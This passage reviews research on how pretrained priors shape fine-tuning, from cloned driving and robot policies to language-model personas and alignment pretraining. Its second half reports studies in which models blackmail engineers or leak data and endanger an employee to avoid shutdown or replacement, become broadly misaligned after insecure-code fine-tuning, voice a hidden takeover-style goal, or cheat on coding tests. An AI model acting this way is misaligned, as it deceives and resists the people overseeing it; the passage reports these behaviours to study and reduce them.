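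Some developers of reasoning models remove the penalty. This ends the pull toward the prior, but the prior may still influence the agent. Cornelisse and colleagues' drivers started from random behaviour, so without the penalty the human prior would have had no influence on them. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning as a copy of its prior, so the range of behaviours the prior is likely to produce still limits what the model can learn. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million probability under the prior, it has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts.

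## Demonstration sets and what fine-tuning does to the style they teach

The probability that a starting policy gives to a rare behaviour depends largely on the demonstrations that it learned to copy. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, analyse the simplest version of behavioural cloning, where a table holds separate probabilities for every state. The clone takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

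$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the demonstrator visited the state and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times they chose $a$ there. In a state that the demonstrator never visited, the clone picks at random.

If we care only about average reward, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can do much better than cloning in the worst case. Given $T$ demonstrations of a task with $S$ states and $H$ steps, the clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a constant times $H^2 S \log T / T$. The $H$ is squared because the clone can make a mistake at any of the $H$ steps, and each mistake can spoil up to $H$ steps.

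But an average can hide poor behaviour around hazards, because hazards are rare in the data, especially when the demonstrators are careful. Suppose that when a cyclist swerves in front of a car, the demonstrator brakes 95% of the time and steers around the cyclist 5% of the time. In 20 recorded swerves, the chance that the demonstrator never steers around the cyclist is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. In that case, the clone gives steering around the cyclist a probability of zero. It takes 90 recorded swerves to bring the chance of missing the manoeuvre below 1%, or about 90,000 recorded trips if a swerve happens once in a thousand trips.

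### What a clone never tries

Wagenmaker and colleagues define demonstrator action coverage to measure this problem. A policy $\pi$ has coverage $\gamma$ if, in every state and at every step,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi_D(a \mid s)$$

for every action $a$, where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the policy tries each of the demonstrator's actions at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does. A learner that practises by running the policy may therefore need up to $1/\gamma$ times as many attempts to come across a given action.

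They prove that cloning can fail to provide any useful coverage. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/8, they construct two tasks and a demonstrator for which a clone trained on fewer than $1/(20\varepsilon)$ demonstrations lacks a necessary action at least half the time. When the action is missing, no policy limited to the clone's actions comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's reward. More practice with the clone doesn't help, because the learner never finds out what the missing action leads to.

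This is a worst-case result for a tabular policy. A neural network generalizes from similar situations and seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero. In a training run of limited length, though, a tiny probability can have the same effect as zero.

One obvious remedy is to have the clone act at random a fixed fraction of the time. This provides coverage, but the clone then acts at random just as often in states where the demonstrator's choice is already clear, and random actions there lower its reward. On some tasks, to keep the clone's guarantee on average reward, the fraction must shrink almost in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and coverage shrinks with it.

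### Cloning that allows for uncertainty

Posterior cloning adds randomness only where the data leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. It starts by treating every possible demonstrator policy as equally likely, then averages over these policies, weighting each by how well it explains the data. With $A$ available actions, the average in any visited state is

$$\hat\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}.$$

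If braking and steering around are the only two actions, and the driver never steered around in 20 recorded swerves, this gives steering around a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%. The probability would be 1/3 after one such swerve and 1/1,002 after 1,000, so the policy copies the driver more closely as the number of recorded swerves grows.

Wagenmaker and colleagues mix this policy into the ordinary clone with a weight of one over the largest of $A$, $H$ and $\log(HT)$. In a ten-step task with 2,000 demonstrations, the weight is 1/10 and the probability of steering around the cyclist is about 1/220, roughly an eleventh of the demonstrator's rate. They prove that the mixture keeps the clone's guarantee on average reward, up to a constant factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mixture's coverage of rare actions is about $1/(A+H)$, and no method with the same reward guarantee can achieve more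 than about $1/A$.

The extra randomness does little harm on average because the clone's actions are also guesses in states with few data. Near a hazard, though, a wrong guess can do much more harm than it does on average, and those states often have the fewest data. Posterior cloning lets later training select unusual manoeuvres, but it doesn't identify which of them are safe.

For robots with continuous actions, Wagenmaker and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by training many networks (100 worked well in one test), each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. They then add noise to the demonstrated actions, more where the networks disagree, and train a diffusion policy on the result. This addresses the same false certainty that Rudner and colleagues found in cloned priors, but by changing the starting policy instead of a penalty.

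### Better starting policies for fine-tuning

In the main comparison, the robot practised each task 2,000 times with its pretrained policy, and a second network learned from the successes and failures to score actions. At every step, the robot then sampled several actions from the policy and took the highest-scoring one. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, this raised the ordinary clone's average success rate from 22.2% to 36.3%, and the posterior clone's from 23.5% to 63.4%. A clone with the same amount of noise everywhere went from 20.9% to 47.6%. On three tasks from another simulator, the posterior clone finished 2 to 13 percentage points ahead of the ordinary one. With two other fine-tuning methods, the posterior clone reached 75% success on some of these tasks with about half as much practice as the ordinary one.

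Wagenmaker and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm, using ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot and 100 practice runs per task. Fine-tuning raised the ordinary clone's successes from 3 to 5 in 20 attempts, and the posterior clone's from 7 to 13. When the task was to pick up a banana, the ordinary clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. These figures are rough because each comes from only 20 attempts.

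The benefit could have come from more varied practice or from a wider choice of actions afterwards. To separate the two, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy for practice and the other for the final test on a simulated lifting task. Practising with the ordinary clone and testing with the posterior one gave 82.7% success, about the same as using the posterior clone for both. The reverse combination gave 29.4%, well below the 68.1% from using the ordinary clone for both. In this method, then, the ordinary clone mainly limited which actions the robot could choose from after training, since the scoring network could select only actions that the policy offered.

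### Moving a driving style

A policy cloned from demonstrations may learn a minority style but rarely use it. If nine drivers in ten wait behind a cyclist and one overtakes, an accurate clone overtakes one time in ten. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to shift a driving policy toward the less common, more aggressive behaviour. The policy was pretrained on 6 million samples of ordinary driving from the car maker Li Auto. It planned the next four seconds of driving from camera images, laser measurements and the car's recent motion.

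The fine-tuning used 3,835 short recordings of aggressive human driving, from scenes found with the help of records of people taking over from the automated system, for example because it was too conservative. The reward measured how close each plan came to the path of the aggressive human driver in the same scene, both on average and at the end. Human preference entered through the choice of recordings, not through people comparing the policy's plans, as the title might suggest. A second loss, with a small weight, encouraged the policy to keep producing the plans of its pretrained version.

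Several examples show the change around hazards. In one, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle were ahead in the car's lane, and another vehicle was approaching in the opposite lane. The pretrained policy planned to stay behind the pedestrians or cyclists, while the fine-tuned one planned to pass them in the opposite lane. In another, both policies planned to go around, but the fine-tuned one did so faster. These are selected examples, so we don't know how often such changes occurred. We also don't know whether the new manoeuvres would have caused more collisions, because the researchers compared planned paths without having a car carry them out.

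The broader measurements do show a shift in style. Five annotators judged plans for 199 scenes without knowing which policy had produced them. They judged that the reinforcement-learning policy matched the aggressive style at least as well as the pretrained policy in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for supervised fine-tuning on the same recordings. These rates probably overstate the difference in everyday driving, because they count ties in favour of the fine-tuned policies and because Li and colleagues picked scenes where the pretrained policy clearly departed from the desired style.

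On the full set of aggressive test recordings, reinforcement learning reduced the average distance between the planned and human paths by 25%, compared with 16% for supervised fine-tuning. On ordinary driving, reinforcement learning reduced this distance by 13%, while supervised fine-tuning increased it by 18%. However, reinforcement learning also made the policy's plans less varied, and its best plan out of several was further from the human path than before. Rewarding closeness to a single recorded path encourages this, because if some aggressive drivers overtake and others wait, the policy gets the most reward by always choosing whichever path is closest on average.

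Raising the weight of the loss that preserved the pretrained behaviour from the usual 0.001 to 0.1 could prevent most of this narrowing. At the higher weight, the plans for the aggressive test scenes stayed as varied as those of the pretrained policy. The fine-tuned policy still achieved about 85% of the reduction in average distance, so fine-tuning could change the usual style a lot without removing the alternatives.

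### Changing the examples instead of the weights

In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) made a simulated car change style without further training. Fifteen people drove routes in a simulator three times each, under instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively. The aggressive drives were on average 79% faster than the conservative ones on the same routes. The researchers stored the recordings for each style in a separate database.

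At every step, the driving agent searches one of these databases for the two recorded moments most similar to its current situation. It plans its path using its own camera image and what the human driver saw and did next in those two moments. The agent uses the same network weights for all three styles and gets no label naming the style, but it first has to be fine-tuned to use the examples.

Switching the search from the conservative database to the aggressive one raised the agent's average speed by 19.8%, from 5.05 to 6.05 metres per second, and its acceleration by 24.9%. Its overall driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, changed by only about 1%. In a video of one route, the agent overtakes a cyclist immediately when using the aggressive database but waits behind the cyclist when using the conservative one.

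Naming the style in the prompt of SimLingo, the driving model that PersonaDrive builds on, changed its speed by only 6.2%. SimLingo had no special training to follow style names, so this doesn't show that examples are always more effective than instructions. Reinforcement learning produced a wider range of speeds than either method. In *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the policy learns to correct the speed and steering of a cloned driver, under a reward that depends on the instruction. In Srewa and colleagues' comparison, the *Drive My Way* system drove 25% faster in its aggressive style than in its conservative one, though its driving score fell from 82.7 to 79.5.

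The reward in Drive My Way includes a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision, both of which a language model sets for each instruction and type of scene. This makes caution around other road users part of the task as well as a matter of style. In PersonaDrive, caution depends on the examples, so an agent can copy a cautious response to a hazard only if its database contains a similar enough situation. Average speed and the driving score don't measure how much room the cars leave a pedestrian.

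### Copying a cautious or an aggressive teacher

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of each driving style. Its policy learned over 100 billion simulated steps of self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles. An input setting makes the policy drive cautiously, normally or aggressively. The paper tested it on 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles, each run under eight kinds of traffic. At the normal setting, the policy's main problem was hesitation. It ran out of time in 23% of the runs and caused a collision in about 4%.

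The researchers trained the policy for another billion steps in several ways. In two versions, the policy stayed on the normal setting but learned to copy its own cautious or aggressive behaviour. A run scores zero on the benchmark if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and position in the lane, up to a maximum of 100.

| Training of the normal setting | Score | Runs with an at-fault collision |
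|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.5 | 3.8% |
| More self-play | 58.7 | 2.2% |
| Copying the cautious style | 61.2 | 1.9% |
| Copying the aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.5% |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.6% |

Both versions also continued self-play, and that extra training accounts for most of the fall in collisions in the version that copied the cautious style. The version that copied the aggressive teacher scored more than four points higher than the cautious one but had more than double the collision rate. Which is better depends on how bad a collision is compared with a late arrival, and the benchmark counts them as equally bad. The two versions would tie if each at-fault collision carried an extra penalty of about 164 points.

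CounterPlay avoids much of this trade-off by copying different styles in different situations. When a car fails, the program returns the simulation to an earlier moment and retries in five styles. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal without a collision and causes no new or earlier accident for other vehicles. It then checks that the retry succeeds again with new random choices. The normal setting learns to copy these successful retries. This repaired 46% of the runs that had timed out, while more self-play repaired 5%. CounterPlay would remain a better choice than copying the cautious style throughout until each collision carried an extra penalty of more than about 760 points.

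When the retries used the original style, the hesitation persisted and the score rose only to 59.8, because the policy rarely produced the behaviour it needed to learn. A clone's habits can persist for the same reason. Wei and colleagues could supply the missing behaviour because the policy already had other styles to draw on. Retrying only in the aggressive style scored 65.8, nearly as high as using all five styles, but caused collisions in 3.1% of runs.

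### When fine-tuning destroys a wanted gait

Training can also change a style that a walking robot's designers wanted to keep. *PreCi* (Jung, Gu and colleagues, 2025) started with a hand-built controller for Digit, a full-size humanoid robot. The controller produces a regular, symmetric gait and plans each step as if the robot's centre of mass stayed at a constant height. A neural network learned to copy the controller, which supplied the right action even in states the network reached only through its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for following speed and direction commands over varied terrain.

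Without anything to preserve the gait, the network began to swing the robot's legs inward and place its feet closer together. In the training simulator, this steadied the torso and reduced sideways motion, which earned more reward. Outside that simulator, it made the robot trip over its own feet. Jung and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting" of motion style. The original foot spacing had provided a safety margin that was given too little weight in the training reward.

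Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's average action $\mu(s)$ toward the controller's action $a_C(s)$:

$$w\,e^{-\dot z^2/\sigma}\,\lVert a_C(s) - \mu(s)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\dot z$ is the robot's vertical speed, and $w$ and $\sigma$ are constants the designer chooses. The pull is strongest when vertical speed is zero, as the controller assumes. It drops to 37% of its full strength when $\dot z^2$ equals $\sigma$, and to less than 2% at twice that speed. Like a KL penalty, this term discourages departing from a prior, but it does so only weakly where the controller is likely to be wrong.

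Jung and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the adjustable pull, with a constant pull in every state, and with no pull. In a second simulator, all three versions climbed a 14-degree slope every time, while the original controller always failed. The error in following the commanded speed was 18.9% with the adjustable pull, 28.7% with the constant one and 30.7% with none. On the real robot, the adjustable version reached 1.5 metres per second and the constant one reached 1.1. The researchers stopped testing the version with no pull at 1.0 metres per second because it kept tripping.

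The constant pull also preserved the controller's weaknesses. On a slippery board covered with poppy seeds, the original controller and the version with a constant pull both failed all three trials, slipping in a similar way. The version with no pull succeeded twice, and the version with an adjustable pull succeeded all three times. Three trials are too few to rank the methods precisely. The experiments also measured falls, speed and accuracy, but did not directly measure how much of the gait survived. Gu (2026) later called the approach "preservative fine-tuning" in *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*.

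### A starting choice that washes out

Some choices made before fine-tuning have little effect on the result. In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to change the noise prior, the distribution of random numbers that a generative robot policy turns into actions. They replaced the standard bell curve with alternatives closer to useful actions. One alternative started from the pretrained policy's partly finished actions, which were about three times closer to the demonstrated actions.

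For a network that started with random weights, this alternative raised the success rate from about 18% to 28% on five simulated kitchen tasks. The advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network instead. Over more than 100,000 simulated runs with three pretrained models, the alternatives nearly always did no better than the bell curve, and some did worse. In 1,250 runs on real two-armed robots, three of the four alternatives were statistically indistinguishable from the bell curve and the fourth did worse. Each noise prior had only 250 real runs, so these tests could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

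The exception was when the researchers used just 5% of the demonstrations, about 10 to 20 per task. One alternative then succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the bell curve. With 25% or more of the demonstrations, no alternative had a significant advantage.

In theory, fine-tuning should remove the effect of the noise prior, because the network learns to turn the chosen noise into the demonstrated actions. If it learned this perfectly, every noise prior would produce the same distribution of actions. The choice can still affect how hard this is to learn, which may explain why it mattered for untrained networks and very small datasets.

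Xu and colleagues found that the encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images and instructions, mattered much more than the noise prior. Training the encoder at a tenth of the usual rate reduced simulated success from 56–59% to 41–43%, whichever of three noise priors they used, and reduced success on the real robots from 37% to 28%. They conclude that the quality of the pretrained encoder matters more than the choice of noise prior. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it changed how quickly the encoder adapted during fine-tuning, not what it had learned in pretraining.

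The study measured success and partial progress, not style. Predicted actions were similar on average across four noise priors, so a large difference in ordinary behaviour is unlikely, but an average over typical situations could miss a difference near a rare hazard. Each comparison varied the noise prior while keeping the same pretrained policy and demonstrations, so the result gives no reason to think that a different pretrained policy or more cautious demonstrators would leave the robot's habits unchanged. The result also doesn't contradict the success of noise steering, where the network is frozen and so can't adapt to cancel the effect of the chosen noise.

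## How pretraining text shapes a language model's conduct in risky situations

In pretraining, a language model learns from text written by careful experts, liars, and novelists inventing dialogue for murderous computers, among others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation of how one assistant's conduct arises from this mixture. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

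What a person writes next depends on their beliefs, aims and temperament. To predict text well, a network has to model these things, so pretraining gives it many personas it can express, each with consistent traits and values. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users in a dialogue. When a user asks for something dangerous, the reply is roughly what the network predicts this character would write.

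On this view, each fine-tuning example is evidence about who is speaking. The strictest version treats training as an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i, \text{persona}).$$

The first factor is the prior, which comes from pretraining. The formula has the same form as the solution to reward maximization with a KL penalty, except that the likelihood of the examples replaces the exponentiated reward.

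In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people, though nothing in the examples mentions it. Marks and colleagues explain this as a change in the probabilities of different personas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior gives 99% to an honest programmer, who puts a security hole in 1% of answers, and 1% to a malicious one, who does so in half of them. One example of unrequested insecure code cuts the odds of honesty from 99:1 to about 2:1, and a second raises the malicious persona's probability to 96%. If the prompts ask for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, so the examples leave the odds at 99:1. Models fine-tuned with such prompts do not in fact become broadly misaligned.

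The Assistant is an AI, so the network should also draw on the AIs in its pretraining text, many of which are villains. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the reasoning that followed gave the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they consider it very unlikely that post-training would have encouraged it.

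### Persona directions before and after post-training

If post-training selects a persona, the ingredients should exist beforehand. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved at 17 points in pretraining. They had each copy write about a character with a certain trait, such as evil, and about one with the opposite trait. For each set of texts they averaged the network's internal activations at one layer, and took the difference:

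$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

Adding a multiple of a trait's direction $v$ to the model's activations while it writes should make the trait stronger. The first effective directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The direction for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, but the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of about 73 degrees. That is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still make the finished assistant express the traits by adding early directions to it. Preference optimisation weakened the directions for evil and sycophancy more than any other stage, but did not remove them.

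Post-training therefore seems to adjust traits that the network could already represent. But a direction shows only what a model can be made to express, so two models could have the same direction for evil and still differ greatly in how often they do harm when not steered.

### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything an AI assistant does. They describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant, so it might depart from that role. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

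Post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between personas. A model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 only for those questions. In the second case no persona is dishonest, but the system still misleads its users, and examining each persona's values would not reveal this.

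One experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a problem about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other voices it writes, but the experiment doesn't show which.

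Marks and colleagues also think the strict Bayesian version is too strong, partly because post-training creates some internal features that the pretrained network lacks. They expect much longer post-training to allow more behaviour that doesn't come from any persona. However, they had not noticed their account becoming less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Training on text about AI conduct

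Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several developers, including Anthropic, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). To test such a claim, researchers need models that differ only in their pretraining text about AI.

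Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. One version used ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more versions used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AIs in these documents behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

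The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, the AI's own. The misaligned option always offered the AI some advantage, such as survival, resources or influence. The researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind from each of 2,671 scenarios, and none from the other 1,503.

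In scenarios with matching documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, bad examples raised it to 51%, and good examples lowered it to 9%. In scenarios without matching documents, the rate was 40% with ordinary text, 22% with filtering, 40% with bad examples and 6% with good examples. Good examples therefore also helped in scenarios they did not describe, while the small increase from bad examples appeared only in scenarios with matching documents.

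Each question had two options and appeared in both orders, so a model would score 50% by guessing or by always picking the first answer. Confusion may therefore partly explain the rates of 45% and 51%, but not the 9%. The model trained on ordinary text did have the strongest bias toward one position.

All the models then went through the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimisation. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. These late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions that got them throughout. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents. The last column is for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

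| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good examples at the very end | 1% | 9% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74% | 43% |

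The advantage of good examples persisted after post-training, though models trained on them scored two to four points lower on average on tests of general ability. It also persisted after a further 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. But the baseline of 34% is high. With the same instruction, three publicly available assistants of similar size, Llama 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 2, chose the misaligned option 19%, 13% and 8% of the time. None had this special pretraining, though all were trained on far more text. Good examples made a large difference to a model with modest training, but models trained in other ways reached similar scores without them.

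The good examples also worked better when they resembled the test. Tice and colleagues rewrote classic novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Many of the tokens in a story go to plot and scenery, and the model may also have been too small to apply a lesson from a friendly adventure to a decision about deceiving its developers.

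Good examples also did not protect the models against later harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and every one became broadly misaligned. In Bayesian terms, the better prior was too weak to outweigh the new evidence.

### When bad examples left a better model

In the table, the model given bad examples throughout training ended at 21%, well below the 34% for the model given no synthetic documents. If post-training only weakened the prior, the first model should have ended above 34%.

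Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target, because a model with a clear concept of an AI deceiving its developers can learn to reject such deception from fewer examples. The exposure would have to come early, since the models that saw bad examples only late ended at 42% and 43%. Before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model with bad examples throughout began to make far fewer misaligned choices, although the share of bad examples in its text had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for this. They trained each version only once, so the reversal could also be an accident of a single run. Their error bars cover differences in how they phrased the questions, not differences between training runs.

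A second experiment makes it less likely that the earlier result was an accident. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the same good or bad documents. The model then received reasoning post-training but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the model given good documents still did best and the one given bad documents did worst, but the gap was smaller.

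The two kinds of document mostly led to similar scores on seven conversational tests. Both models did at least as well as a model trained on neither kind, and the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples on a test of concern for long-term human well-being. The three models did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted as agents, such as working on coding problems they could pass only by cheating.

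OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making AI misconduct more salient. This fits the idea of persona selection only if the documents change how probable a bad persona is and, separately, make the difference between good and bad personas clearer. Later training can then use that clearer difference to push toward good conduct, even if the documents had made bad conduct more likely. Neither study measured the two effects separately.

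### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted reflections into ordinary web pages, in the voice of the persona they wanted, rather than adding documents about AI. Another language model wrote the reflections by following a constitution, a document that sets out the values the assistant should have. Each reflection began with a special marker and discussed the preceding part of the page in the first person. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about 10% of documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and the rest was a random sample of harmless text, so that the persona wouldn't appear only beside harmful material.

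The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Reflections appeared from the start of pretraining in the early version, but only in the final stage in the late version. Both versions trained on the same tokens, so only the timing differed. All models then learned from 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke in the persona's voice.

Minder and colleagues measured conduct with moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. Hiding them counts as the risky choice because it involves deception. Small models often hedge when they answer freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave the two options.

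The model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late reflections and 18 points less often than a model with none, so late reflections brought no improvement here. The models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Late reflections were enough for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

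Among 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the early version outperformed the late one by only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger run had both more parameters and more text, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. Early reflections lost most of their extra benefit on the dilemmas when the researchers replaced the persona's answers in the 300,000 conversations with the original answers from public datasets. According to Minder and colleagues, the assistant uses the values of the persona from pretraining only if post-training attaches it to that persona, a link they call persona binding.

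They also tested for traces of pretraining by removing every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution from the post-training data, then giving the models prompts that called for that article. The early model still cited it at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did. The early model could have learned of the article only in pretraining, though citing an article isn't the same as acting on it.

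Further training weakened the effect. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, all the models made riskier choices, although the early ones still chose more safely than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier post-training restored most of the models' lost caution. A developer can therefore maintain the early values with a small amount of safety data, but they weaken without it.

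### Why early text mattered in one study and less in the other

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples at the very end of training gave most of the benefit. The result after post-training was 9%, the same as with eleven times as many examples spread throughout training. In Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, reflections added late in training brought no benefit.

Scale is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results. Tice and colleagues' models had more than twice as many parameters as the larger models in the other study and were trained on slightly more text. If scale alone made early text more valuable, Tice and colleagues should have found a large advantage for it.

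The tests differ more. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI facing the same choice as the test question and explain its decision, so a model can score well by remembering what AIs do in such scenarios. Recent exposure may be enough for that. Even the test scenarios that had no matching documents came from the same kind of AI safety writing. In the other study, the model had to apply values from comments on web pages to a decision about a drug trial. Learning to do that may take much longer practice across many subjects.

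Whether the text is written in the first or third person may matter too. When Minder and colleagues trained a small model on reflections written in the third person, it followed the constitution hardly better than a model trained without reflections. Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe AIs from the outside, and may work by supplying facts about how AIs behave, which a model can learn late in training. First-person reflections may instead give the model practice in speaking as the persona.

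Tice and colleagues also post-trained their models differently, using standard conversations unrelated to their synthetic documents. If early text shows its full effect only with matching post-training, their experiment would have missed some of that effect. Their best models were also already at 9%, which left little room for an early advantage to appear.

The two sets of results agree in places. When given no instruction about how to behave, Tice and colleagues' post-trained models made misaligned choices 13% of the time with good examples throughout, 15% with good examples at the very end, and 24% with good examples in midtraining only. Whether bad examples left the model better or worse than the baseline also depended on when they appeared. To settle the question, researchers would have to give models equal amounts of both kinds of text, early or late, and test them all on the same unfamiliar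 dilemmas.

### Documents that explain the demonstrations

Under the Bayesian formula, fine-tuning examples that two personas would be equally likely to produce can't change the odds between them, so the prior should determine which one the model ends up with.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether documents a model trains on before fine-tuning affect how it generalises from the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After fine-tuning, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American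 positions on political questions. In both cases, the model generalised less well when it was trained on the documents alone, without the cheese conversations.

The same method changed conduct in a more realistic situation. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on documents about the specification, then on short conversations consistent with it. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, came across signs that it would be replaced, and had an opportunity to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Unlike Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, this test required the model to use tools and notice the opportunity itself.

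The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3, both 32-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. When the documents were combined with fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to match the results of fine-tuning alone.

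With enough demonstrations, the earlier documents can stop mattering. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With 80,000, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents, provided the conversations included reasoning. The test may have become too easy to reveal a remaining difference, but the formula also predicts this result, since enough clear evidence outweighs any nonzero prior.

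What the documents say about a rule also matters. When the spec contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding many detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash and found that the chat fine-tuning stage made the traits robust, including in unfamiliar situations. This again suggests that documents work best when followed by demonstrations.

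### A few examples that point the other way

In these experiments the demonstrations agreed with the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a few demonstrations conflict with the documents. The models assigned trading crews to jobs in an invented world. A model could choose a crew because it was the cheapest or because it was the right choice under a set of fairness rules called the Charter. One 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the Charter, then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same crew.

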